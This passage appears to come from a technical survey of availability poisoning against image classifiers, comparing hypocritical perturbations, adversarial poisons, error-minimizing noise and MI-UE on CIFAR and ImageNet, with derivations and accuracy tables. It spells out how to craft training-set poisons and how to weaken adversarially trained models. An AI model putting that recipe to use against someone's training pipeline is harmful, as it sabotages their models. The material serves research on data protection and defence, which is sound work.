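Swapping similar classes gives the weakest poison in both columns. It leaves about 8 points more clean accuracy than swapping dissimilar ones. This may be because similar classes already share many features, so pushing a cat image toward "dog" adds less to mislead the victim. The other three permutations differ by less than 2 points in clean accuracy, which may just be variation between runs.

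The best permutation for ordinary training is still unknown. Fowl and colleagues used a shift of three places and Wang and colleagues a shift of one, but neither group compared its shift with other permutations. Comparing the two groups' results wouldn't settle the question, because their training recipes also differ. Still, the low accuracy on ImageNet with mostly similar targets suggests that a poisoner with many classes can do well without searching for the best permutation.

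## Hypocritical perturbations: lowering the error of a trained model

A poisoner can also run PGD in the opposite direction, so that each training image becomes easier for the surrogate to classify correctly. Researchers call these perturbations hypocritical because they look helpful. They do much less damage than adversarial perturbations if the victim trains normally, but more if the victim uses adversarial training to get a network that resists attack.

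### Making a bad model look good

The idea began as an attack at test time. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, considered the tests that a company runs on a model before putting it to use. They define a hypocritical example as an image x′ within the perturbation budget of an original x, such that the model gets x wrong and x′ right:

$$f(x)\ne y,\qquad f(x')=y,\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

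Hypocritical perturbations are the reverse of adversarial ones, because they change inputs so that a trained model makes fewer errors. In one proposed scenario, a self-driving car must pass a test on a fixed route to get its permit. Someone disguised as a road cleaner makes small changes to the stop signs on that route so that the car's faulty recognition system reads them correctly. The system then fails on ordinary signs elsewhere.

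The attack works on almost any model. These are some of the percent accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training data | Ordinary test images | Hypocritical test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 94.4 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% noisy labels | 9.8 | 100 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Availability poison | 10.42 | 100 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | None (random parameters) | 10.06 | 40.64 |
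| Small fully connected network | None (random parameters) | 8.56 | 99.56 |

The poisoned network is the most relevant case here. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker who can also alter the test images could completely hide the damage from an availability poison. This would weaken a common criticism of such poisons, that the victim will notice the low test accuracy and discard the model.

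### The same perturbation in the training set

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao and colleagues moved the perturbation from the test images to the training images. The poisoner again uses a frozen surrogate trained on clean data, but now solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

The hypocritical objective is the untargeted objective with "max" replaced by "min", or equivalently the class-targeted objective with each class as its own target, g(y) = y. Since a trained surrogate already classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, most of the perturbations only make it more confident. Error-minimizing noise lowers the same loss, but its surrogate trains jointly with the noise.

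Hypocritical perturbations can harm a victim model even though they add features of the correct class. PGD pushes a picture of a dog further toward "dog" by adding non-robust features that really do belong to dogs, and the label is still "dog". An adversarial poison, by contrast, attaches features to the wrong class. But the added features are stronger in the training set than in ordinary photographs. A model that depends on them can learn less about what a dog looks like, and then perform worse on test images, where those features are much fainter.

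In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) added hypocritical perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images of automobiles and left the other nine classes clean. The victim then recognized only 4 percent of clean automobiles. The strengthened features appeared only with the label "automobile", so the victim could use them to tell automobiles from everything else, but clean automobiles don't have them. When Liu and colleagues perturbed all ten classes, the victim's overall accuracy was 71.54 percent, probably because clean images of every class then lack the extra strength, so the remaining features still tend to favor the right class.

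### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tao and colleagues compared the two directions in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature with mean y and d weak features with mean ηy, where η is small. All the features are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². The strong feature represents the visible object, and the weak ones non-robust features.

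The poisoner shifts every weak feature by 2η and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The adversarial shift moves each weak feature against the label, so its mean changes from ηy to −ηy. The hypocritical shift moves it in the label's direction, so its mean changes from ηy to 3ηy.

For data of this kind, the best classifier multiplies each feature by its mean for class +1, adds the products, and predicts the sign of the sum. A victim with unlimited poisoned data would therefore learn one of these weight vectors:

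- (1, η, …, η) from clean data
- (1, −η, …, −η) from adversarially shifted data
- (1, 3η, …, 3η) from hypocritically shifted data

To find the clean accuracy of a classifier with weights w, let μ = (1, η, …, η) be the true means. On a clean example, the label times the classifier's score is normally distributed with mean w·μ and variance σ²‖w‖². The answer is right when this product is positive, so the accuracy is

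$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now write s = dη², which measures the combined strength of the weak features, and set σ = 1. Putting in the three weight vectors gives

$$\text{clean: }\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1+s}\right)\qquad\text{adversarial: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{1+s}}\right)\qquad\text{hypocritical: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3s}{\sqrt{1+9s}}\right)$$

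The figures below are clean accuracy in percent, with the number of weak features that each s requires if η = 0.01.

| s | Weak features | Clean data | Adversarial shift | Hypocritical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1,111 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 89.7 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 98.4 |

Under the adversarial shift, the weak features indicate the wrong class. When s is greater than 1, they outweigh the strong feature, and accuracy falls below the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding more weak features lowers accuracy further.

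Under the hypocritical shift, every weight still has the right sign, but the victim gives the weak features three times the correct weight, so their random variation affects its predictions too much. Accuracy is lowest at s = 1/9 and then rises, because a large enough number of weak features is reliable even with the wrong weight. Tao and colleagues proved that for any positive η both shifts do damage, and that the adversarial shift does more than the hypocritical one.

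How much damage can the hypocritical shift do in this model? The formula for accuracy depends on the angle between w and μ, and the cosine of that angle is

$$\frac{1+3s}{\sqrt{(1+s)(1+9s)}}$$

which is never less than about 0.87, its value at s = 1/3. The learned weights are therefore never more than 30 degrees from the correct ones. It follows that a hypocritical shift of 2η can't lower clean accuracy by more than about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the values of d, η and σ.

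### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on hypocritical images with a max-norm budget of 8/255, and it reached 61.35 percent clean accuracy. The same architecture reached 94.62 percent when trained on clean images and 15.70 percent when trained on their class-targeted poison. Accuracy fell to 13.58 percent when all images of a class shared one hypocritical perturbation, and to 9.40 percent when they shared an adversarial one. Each figure comes from a single run.

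Later groups found a larger gap between the two kinds of poison. Liu and colleagues got 8.17 percent accuracy with Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison, compared with 71.54 percent for hypocritical perturbations. *APBench* (2023), a benchmark of availability poisons, reports 6.27 and 70.38 percent. Hypocritical perturbations are also weaker when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. When Liu and colleagues tested four other convolutional networks, accuracy was 78 to 82 percent with hypocritical perturbations and 8 to 10 percent with the class-targeted poison.

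The Gaussian model correctly predicts the order of the two poisons but greatly underestimates the hypocritical effect. Accuracy fell by 33 points in Tao and colleagues' experiment, almost ten times the largest drop possible under the model.

### Why deep networks lose more than the model predicts

The size of the shift may explain part of the discrepancy. Tao and colleagues chose 2η for mathematical convenience, but a real poisoner may be able to move a non-robust feature by many times its natural strength. Suppose 500 weak features have η = 0.01, and the poisoner shifts each by 0.2 instead of 0.02. The victim then gives them 21 times their proper weight, and with σ = 1 its clean accuracy falls from 84.7 to 66.5 percent, which is much closer to the experiments. Nobody can measure η directly for photographs, so this is only a possibility. Liu and colleagues did find that doubling the budget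 to 16/255 made the hypocritical poison stronger, leaving 58.3 percent accuracy instead of 71.54.

In this model, no hypocritical shift can push accuracy below chance, because every weight keeps the right sign. The CIFAR-10 results agree with this, since even the version with one perturbation per class left accuracy above chance (10 percent).

The model also assumes an ideal learner, which gives every feature exactly the weight that the poisoned data justify. Deep networks instead tend to pick up a few easily learned features and neglect others that would also predict the label, which is called simplicity bias. In a related effect called gradient starvation, once some features have made the training loss small, little gradient is left for learning the rest.

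Tao and colleagues illustrate this with images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck. A VGG-16 network trained on these images classified 99.9 percent correctly, but only 49.1 percent when the digits were random. With two classes that is no better than guessing, so the network had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks.

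In another experiment, the poisoner adds one random pattern, unrelated to the class, to all the images of a class. This lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12 percent. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) likewise found that synthetic noise is enough to poison a training set if a linear classifier can separate the noise of different classes. An ideal learner would use both the pattern and the photograph. Simplicity bias seems the most convincing explanation, since it accounts for a large loss of accuracy even when the added features point to the right class.

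Network depth may also matter. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images can still reach more than 30 percent accuracy, while deep networks fall to about 10 percent, although deep networks do far better on clean data. It attributes this to small input changes growing as they pass through the layers. Linear classifiers and the victim in the Gaussian model both lack such layers. The paper's main comparison leaves out hypocritical perturbations, so applying this explanation to them is an extrapolation.

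### Adversarial training reverses the order

Adversarial training undoes most of the damage to clean accuracy from either poison. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained models reached 84.18 percent clean accuracy after training on the class-targeted poison and 86.74 percent after training on the hypocritical one, compared with 85.18 percent after training on clean data. But these figures don't measure robustness to attacks at test time, which is the main purpose of adversarial training.

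Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* whether a poisoner could take away this robustness. They call such an attempt a stability attack and measure its success by the victim's robust accuracy, which is the victim's accuracy on test images under a fresh adversarial attack. An ordinarily trained network is unsuitable for this test because its robust accuracy is close to zero even without a poison.

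Their theory uses the same Gaussian features, but the poisoner shifts all of them by ε, including the strong one. This exactly matches the hypocritical objective when the surrogate is the best linear classifier for clean data and the loss is logistic, because moving every feature by ε toward the label then lowers the loss most.

The victim then trains adversarially. Suppose its defense budget, the size of the perturbations it prepares for, is also ε. At each step the trainer moves every feature with a positive weight by ε against the label, and the classifier learns from the shifted features. The table shows the resulting feature means for class +1.

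| Training data | Strong feature | Weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial shift | 1 − 2ε | η − 2ε |
| Hypocritical shift | 1 | η |

If ε is at least η/2, the adversarial shift leaves the weak features with a mean of zero or less, so they don't help the classifier. Giving them negative weights doesn't help either, because the trainer would then shift them the other way. The strong feature is still useful as long as ε is less than 1/2. Tao and colleagues proved that under these two conditions the best linear classifier uses only the strong feature. The poison is therefore harmless, because this is the robust classifier the victim wanted.

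The hypocritical shift and the trainer's perturbation cancel, so the classifier trains on data with the original means, 1 and η, as it would in ordinary training on clean data. It therefore learns to use the weak features, which an attacker can reverse at test time. If ε = 2η, σ ≤ 1/3 and d ≥ 3/η², the classifier's accuracy under attack is below 1 percent. A classifier that used only the strong feature would score above 99 percent under the same attack if σ ≤ (1 − 2η)/3.

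The proofs cover only linear classifiers with unlimited data. The proof for the case where the poison is harmless also requires the defense budget to match the poison budget. Wang, Wang and Wang destroyed robust accuracy with adversarial perturbations, but they used a poison budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

### How much robustness the victim loses

For photographs, Tao and colleagues switched to a slightly robust surrogate, which they trained adversarially for ten passes over the data with a small budget of 2/255. They then ran 100 steps of PGD to lower the surrogate's loss on each training image, with a poison budget of 8/255. They based the choice of surrogate on the Gaussian model, where the clean-data classifier can withstand perturbations of size η but not much larger ones. Of the surrogate budgets they tried, 2/255 lowered the victim's robust accuracy most.

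The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a defense budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and is the most reliable of the tests used. All figures are percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training set | Clean images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| Fowl and colleagues' poison | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
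| Hypocritical poison | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

The adversarial poison lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points but barely affects robustness. The hypocritical poison lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.5 points and raises clean accuracy by 6. A victim who checked only clean accuracy would think the poisoned network was better. The hypocritical poison also lowers accuracy under PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other architectures.

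Adversarial perturbations did cause harm on some other datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, adversarial perturbations made with the same slightly robust surrogate lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.50 to 42.48 percent, and hypocritical perturbations lowered it to 35.43 percent. Hypocritical perturbations also did more harm on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 24.30 percent to 22.71 with adversarial perturbations and to 18.74 with hypocritical ones.

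Tao and colleagues also checked whether the victim had learned more non-robust features. They repeated Ilyas and colleagues' random-target experiment, using adversarially trained victims to make the perturbations. A new network trained on the relabeled images reached 27.46 percent clean accuracy when the perturbations came from a victim trained on clean data, and 56.77 percent when they came from the hypocritically poisoned victim. The poisoned victim's perturbations evidently contained much more information that another network could use, as the theory predicts.

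This poison was designed to defeat adversarial training, but it was weaker than the 2021 version against ordinary training, leaving a ResNet-18 with 75.92 percent clean accuracy. The poisoned images can still help a victim who has some clean data. Adversarial training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave 30.65 percent accuracy under PGD. Adding the other nine tenths in hypocritical form raised this to 41.51 percent, still well short of the 50.63 percent from a fully clean set.

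Robust error-minimizing noise, a variant made with a more elaborate procedure, does about as much damage as hypocritical perturbations. The difference under AutoAttack was only 0.3 points, within the variation between runs, although Tao and colleagues call their own method reliably more effective. Their method has a clearer advantage in speed, poisoning CIFAR-10 in 36 minutes instead of more than 22 hours.

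### A larger defense budget

In the Gaussian model, the victim can recover the robust classifier by raising the defense budget from ε to ε + η. The victim's training perturbation then cancels both the poison and the natural strength of the weak features, so their mean becomes zero. With any smaller budget, the classifier still uses all the weak features.

For other data, Tao and colleagues proved that a budget of 2ε is always enough to cover attacks within ε of the original image. Every image in that range is also within 2ε of the poisoned image, so the loss that the victim minimizes is at least as large as the worst loss within ε of the original. The proof does not establish whether a network can achieve a low loss with such a large budget.

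In practice, a defense budget between ε and 2ε worked best. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 on the hypocritical CIFAR-10 set increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44 to 48.63 percent, slightly higher than that of the network trained on clean data with the usual budget. Clean accuracy fell from 88.07 to 80.00 percent, so the larger budget removed the poison's apparent benefit as well as its damage. Two other forms of adversarial training gave similar results, with best budgets of 12/255 and 14/255.

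The victim also has to find the right defense budget, which takes repeated runs of a training method that already needs a lot of compute. The victim may not know the poisoner's budget either. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024), larger hypocritical perturbations on CIFAR-100 led to lower robust accuracy, so a defense budget chosen for a poison of 8/255 may be too small for a larger one.

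## Adversarial poisons and error-minimizing noise: measured strength

Error-minimizing noise lowers the same loss as hypocritical perturbations, but its surrogate model starts untrained and learns from the noisy images while the noise is still being optimized. This makes the noise a much stronger poison. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reaches about 20 to 24 percent clean accuracy with error-minimizing noise, compared with 61 to 72 percent with hypocritical perturbations.

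### Training the surrogate and the noise together

Huang and colleagues state the problem as two nested minimizations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

They solve it by alternating two steps. The surrogate starts from random parameters and trains on a few batches with the current noise. The poisoner then holds the surrogate fixed and goes through the whole training set, using PGD with the sign reversed to make every image easier for the surrogate to classify. These two steps repeat until the surrogate's error rate on the perturbed images falls below a small threshold.

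The surrogate has to train only briefly between updates of the noise. If it trained fully each time, it would learn to recognize dogs from the dogs' own features, and the noise could only strengthen features it already used, which would make the noise close to a hypocritical perturbation. A surrogate that has barely started training is still bad at recognizing dogs, so the noise can give it an easier way to fit the label. If its error rate drops below the threshold this early, it is probably relying mostly on the noise.

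The poisoner can compute a separate perturbation for each image or a single pattern for each class. According to Zhang and colleagues, error-minimizing noise is often stronger when computed per class, while error-maximizing noise is typically stronger when computed per image.

### The first comparison

Huang and colleagues found an error-maximizing baseline weaker than their error-minimizing noise, but reported the result as accuracy curves, without a table of final figures. Their baseline was a single PGD attack of 20 steps, which is probably too few for a fair test. Fowl and colleagues measured 19.85 percent accuracy with error-minimizing noise, and their untargeted poison was already slightly stronger at 50 steps. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' class-targeted version was far weaker at 10 steps, so adversarial poisons seem to become stronger than error-minimizing noise somewhere between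 10 and 50 steps.

The comparison was also uneven because error-minimizing noise carries over from one round to the next, so each image's perturbation goes through many more than 20 steps by the end. Huang and colleagues' result was probably correct for the attack they ran, but it is little evidence about adversarial poisons made with 250 steps.

### Later comparisons on convolutional networks

Fowl and colleagues reran the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 victim trained from scratch. Two groups that invented neither method have since tested both. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the first 100 classes of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used both CIFAR datasets and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with a fifth of the ImageNet data. The figures below are a ResNet-18's clean accuracy in percent. Zhang and colleagues' rows are for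 image-by-image noise.

| Dataset | Tested by | No poison | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fowl and colleagues | 94.56 | 19.85 | 6.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | 94.50 | 20.61 | 9.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* | 76.65 | 2.09 | 3.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhang and colleagues | 70.86 | 9.07 | 7.05 |
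| ImageNet, 100 classes | Zhang and colleagues | 63.42 | 17.70 | 6.38 |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial poison is stronger in all three tests. The first row slightly overstates its advantage, because Fowl and colleagues' untargeted figure comes from one of their better poisoned datasets. Their class-targeted poison, which depends less on a lucky run, left 7.25 percent accuracy. With that figure, the gaps between the methods are fairly similar across the three tests, at 12.6, 13.0 and 11.5 points.

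Fowl and colleagues describe their advantage over error-minimizing noise as a factor of more than three, which makes it sound larger than it is. Error-minimizing noise lowered the victim's accuracy from 94.56% by about 75 percentage points, and the adversarial poison lowered it by about 88.

With 100 classes, it is less clear which poison is stronger. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that error-minimizing noise is stronger than the adversarial poison on CIFAR-100, and the order is the same for three other convolutional networks. Error-minimizing noise is stronger still on the ImageNet subset, where it reduced accuracy to 1.26 percent. A shortened version of the paper's own method was second strongest there, at 1.95 percent, so the adversarial poison presumably left accuracy above 1.95 percent. Zhang and colleagues found the adversarial poison stronger on both datasets, and the order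 was the same for their ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 victims.

Random guessing among 100 classes gives 1 percent accuracy, so a network with 2.09 or 3.73 percent accuracy is useless, and the difference would hardly matter to someone trying to protect photographs. The 11-point gap in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test would matter more.

When there are many classes, these results apply only to class-targeted poisons. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* calls its version simply "AP", but its result of 3.73 percent on CIFAR-100 suggests that it used fixed targets, since Wang and colleagues got 3.2 percent with them and 42.7 percent without them. An untargeted poison would have been much weaker than error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-100 in either test.

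In Zhang and colleagues' tests, class-wise error-minimizing noise, which adds the same pattern to every image in a class, left 13.27 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.84 percent on CIFAR-100, so it beat the adversarial poison on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it left 47.26 percent and was almost useless. Whether images in a class share one pattern can evidently matter as much as the choice between the two methods.

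### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, whereas a convolutional network scans the image with small filters. All the poisons below from *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* were made with a ResNet-18 surrogate, which is convolutional, so they had to transfer to a quite different kind of network. ViT-B is a large transformer and ViT-Tiny is a small one.

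| Victim and dataset | No poison | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.21 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 66.54 | 4.25 | 3.23 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 77.57 | 25.37 | 35.13 |
| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 45.53 | 20.25 | 20.41 |
| ViT-Tiny, ImageNet, 100 classes | 37.52 | 19.42 | 17.80 |

The adversarial poison's clear lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 3 points on the large ViT-B (*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*), and on the small ViT-Tiny the poison trails by 10 points (Zhang and colleagues). It also loses much of its strength on small, shallow networks. A poisoner who doesn't know the victim's architecture should therefore be more cautious than the ResNet results suggest.

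### Protecting fifty faces

Fowl and colleagues also compared the methods on WebFace, a collection of face photographs, in a setting that Huang and colleagues had introduced. They picked 50 people at random to represent users who wanted protection and perturbed only those people's training pictures, with a budget of 8/255. The victim, an Inception-ResNet convolutional network, trained on these pictures together with clean pictures of the other 10,525 people. Average accuracy was 86 percent without a poison, 16 percent with error-minimizing noise and 8 percent with the class-targeted poison.

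The two methods had different resources. Fowl and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model already trained on WebFace, while Huang and colleagues made their noise using pictures of 100 people from another dataset, CelebA. Some of the 8-point difference could come from the better surrogate rather than the attack itself, and the comparison can't show how much.

Random guessing among more than 10,000 people would almost never be right. A system that recognizes a protected person in 8 percent of photographs may still succeed too often for someone with many pictures online.

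Although a poison does little harm when half the training set is clean, poisoning half a percent of the people works here because the poisoner alters every picture of a protected person. The victim has no clean pictures from which to learn that face.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* shows the same effect on CIFAR-10. When only the airplane images were poisoned, a ResNet-18 recognized 2.2 percent of clean airplanes after training with error-minimizing noise and 0.2 percent after training with the adversarial poison. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 95 percent. When one CIFAR-100 class was poisoned, accuracy on that class fell from 88 percent to 8 percent with error-minimizing noise and 3 percent with the adversarial poison. That difference is only five images, because CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. Still, the adversarial poison was stronger in both single-class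 tests, although it came second in the same paper when all 100 classes were poisoned.

The adversarial poison has a smaller advantage when clean and poisoned images of the same classes are mixed at random. Fowl and colleagues note that adding Huang and colleagues' noisy images to clean data slightly raised the victim's accuracy, while adding their own adversarial images often lowered it. But the adversarial images also raised accuracy when clean data were scarce.

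### Why the same poison gets different scores

A ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison reached 6.27 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark APBench, 7.25 percent in Fowl and colleagues' test, about 8 to 9.5 percent in several other tests, and 11.21 percent in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. Fowl and colleagues report a margin of 0.44 points for their figure, so variation between training runs can't explain the whole range.

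One possible cause is that each group usually generates its own copy of the poison. Judging by Fowl and colleagues' ablation, using 100 PGD steps instead of 250 would be enough to produce most of the difference between the lowest and highest scores.

Error-minimizing noise scored 4.3 points higher in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* than in Fowl and colleagues' test, and the class-targeted poison scored 4.0 points higher. The victim's training recipe is the more likely cause, because using fewer PGD steps in the adversarial attack would have weakened only the class-targeted poison.

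The training recipes differ. Fowl and colleagues trained their victims for 100 passes over the data and lowered the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) in three sudden drops. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* used 200 passes and a learning rate that started at 0.5 and fell smoothly to almost zero. The number of passes may not matter much by itself, since Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted ImageNet poison was almost equally strong after 40 passes and after 100. Neither paper varied the learning rate separately.

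Augmentation is another possible explanation, especially on ImageNet. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, the ImageNet victim trained on whole images, resized and sometimes flipped, and the poisoner prepared the noise with the same alterations. Many ImageNet recipes also crop and rescale images at random, which could disrupt a delicate noise pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation let a ViT-Tiny keep much more of its accuracy on several kinds of poisoned data. This might partly explain why error-minimizing noise left accuracy at 1.26 percent in one ImageNet test and 17.70 percent in the other, though the tests also differed in classes and amount of data.

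Accuracy on clean images also moves up and down during training, so a score from the last pass can differ a little from one taken a few passes earlier. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that this accuracy is less steady with the adversarial poison than with the paper's own method.

Figures from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing poisons. The gap of about 12 points on CIFAR-10 is more trustworthy than the individual scores behind it, because each test trained both victim models the same way.

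### Cost and data

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that its method takes 3.6 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10, about one and a half times as long as error-minimizing noise, which implies that error-minimizing noise takes about 2.4 hours. Fowl and colleagues say that their method usually takes six hours on four GPUs, and that using a pretrained surrogate and a single PGD run per image would make it roughly eight times faster. That would be about 45 minutes on the same four GPUs.

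The two groups used different hardware, and joint training has no fixed length, so these timings don't show which method needs less compute. Both are practical to run on CIFAR-10.

The two methods differ more clearly in the data they need. Adversarial perturbations don't depend on one another, so Fowl and colleagues could perturb ImageNet in batches of 25,000 to save memory. Joint optimization updates the surrogate and all the perturbations together, so it needs the whole dataset at the start. Fowl and colleagues argue that a social media company therefore couldn't use it, because users upload new pictures every day.

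That objection is a bit too strong. A company using class-wise noise could add the stored pattern for a class to any later image of that class. Huang and colleagues' WebFace noise also shows that the poisoner can work with a small substitute collection instead of the victim's full training set. And the adversarial poisoner needs a good classifier already trained on clean data, which the joint method does not. Fowl and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. A large platform could easily get such a classifier, but a single user with a folder of selfies would have to find a suitable public model.

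### The strongest method of 2026

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* introduces MI-UE, named after the mutual information that motivates it. Like error-minimizing noise, MI-UE alternates between training a surrogate and updating the perturbations, but the perturbations minimize a different loss. Lowering this loss makes the surrogate's internal features more similar for images with the same label and less similar for images with different labels. The poisoner runs 100 rounds of ten PGD steps, or 1,000 steps for each image.

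A ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned with MI-UE reached 9.95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, and 1.17 percent on CIFAR-100. Across four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 9.93 to 10.68 percent with MI-UE, 11.21 to 11.80 percent with the adversarial poison, and 23.57 to 24.87 percent with error-minimizing noise. The gap between MI-UE and the adversarial poison was larger on ViT-B, where accuracy with MI-UE was 15.51 percent, almost 9 points lower than with the adversarial poison.

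MI-UE's lead also seems larger at small perturbation budgets. At 4/255, it left only 10.49 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison left 23.79 percent in their own test. The training recipes differ, but at 8/255 that difference shifted the scores by only about 4 points. A poisoner who wants the changes to stay invisible would gain most from MI-UE, provided they have the computing time. It took 45 hours on the ImageNet subset, and with only 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 it left 15.39 percent accuracy, which is worse than the adversarial poison.

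These are the inventors' own measurements. Zhang and colleagues include MI-UE in their survey but not in their accuracy tests, so only one paper supports ranking it first. There is better evidence that adversarial poisons are stronger than image-by-image error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10, at least against convolutional networks trained from scratch. The evidence doesn't justify ranking either of these two older methods above the other when there are 100 classes or the victim is a transformer.

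Fowl and colleagues' poison reduces accuracy to 6.25 percent, compared with 9.95 for MI-UE, but the lower accuracy doesn't make it more protective. Accuracy well below chance means the network makes systematic mistakes, which its owner could exploit, whereas predictions at chance level carry no information about a photograph. With a class-targeted poison, most clean photographs of a class may get the same wrong label, and the owner would need only a few clean, labeled examples to discover the pattern and rename the outputs. If the predicted mistake occurs about half the time, as the relabeling experiments suggest, renaming would raise accuracy from about 7 percent to about 50.

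The ranking also assumes that the victim starts with random parameters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that a network pretrained on other data could bypass the shortcuts in protected data because it already had rich representations of what images show. Many practitioners start from such a network, so whether any of the poisons still works may matter more to them than how the poisons rank on CIFAR-10.

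## Why the two kinds of noise act differently

Both kinds of noise help the victim model predict the training labels, but they affect its predictions on clean photographs differently. Error-minimizing noise adds a new, easily learned pattern that always appears with the right label. Clean photographs lack this pattern, so the victim has to rely on whatever else it has learned. An adversarial poison links the label to features of another class. Clean photographs of that other class contain those features, so the victim tends to give them the wrong label.

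The best-known explanation treats both kinds of noise alike. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* describes them as shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but not in realistic test data. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) call this the predominant explanation but offer another, based on how the training loss varies with the network's parameters.

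### Fitting a linear classifier to the noise

The evidence for the shortcut account comes from a simple test. The experimenter subtracts each original image from its poisoned version, gives the remaining perturbation the image's label, and trains a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. If the classifier can fit them all, the noise is linearly separable. The score is training accuracy, so it measures how easily a simple model can sort the noise by label. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* reports these percentages for CIFAR-10:

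| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Class-targeted adversarial noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Untargeted adversarial noise | 91.5 | 99.9 |

Adversarial perturbations are very regular even though the poisoner computes each one separately. With a linear surrogate, the gradient depends on the image only through the predicted probabilities, so images of dogs pushed toward "truck" all get similar perturbations. Deep surrogates evidently preserve much of this regularity. Untargeted noise may score lower because untargeted attacks scatter a class over several wrong classes.

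The same paper tested whether separable noise is enough to poison a network by generating some without images or a surrogate. The procedure draws random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner for each class, then turns each coordinate into an 8-by-8 block of pixels and scales the result down. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.5 percent clean accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 11.0 percent, compared with 79.7 percent when trained on clean data. The noise took less than three seconds to generate, while error-minimizing and adversarial noise for CIFAR-10 each took about an hour.

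Without the blocks, the victim kept high accuracy when it trained with random crops and flips, even though the noise was still built from separate clusters for each class. The paper's conclusion that linear separability is sufficient is therefore slightly too strong, because the pattern also has to survive the victim's augmentation.

### Noise on top of a photograph

The victim model trains on the noise only after it has been added to photographs, whose much larger variations in brightness can hide a pattern from a linear classifier. Three papers report how well a linear classifier fits whole CIFAR-10 images: *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023), *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. The figures are training accuracy in percent.

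| Tested by | Clean images | With error-minimizing noise | With adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 46.53 | 99.99 | 82.48 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 53.94 | 100.00 | 62.40 |
| *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* | 47.99 | 99.37 | 56.96 |

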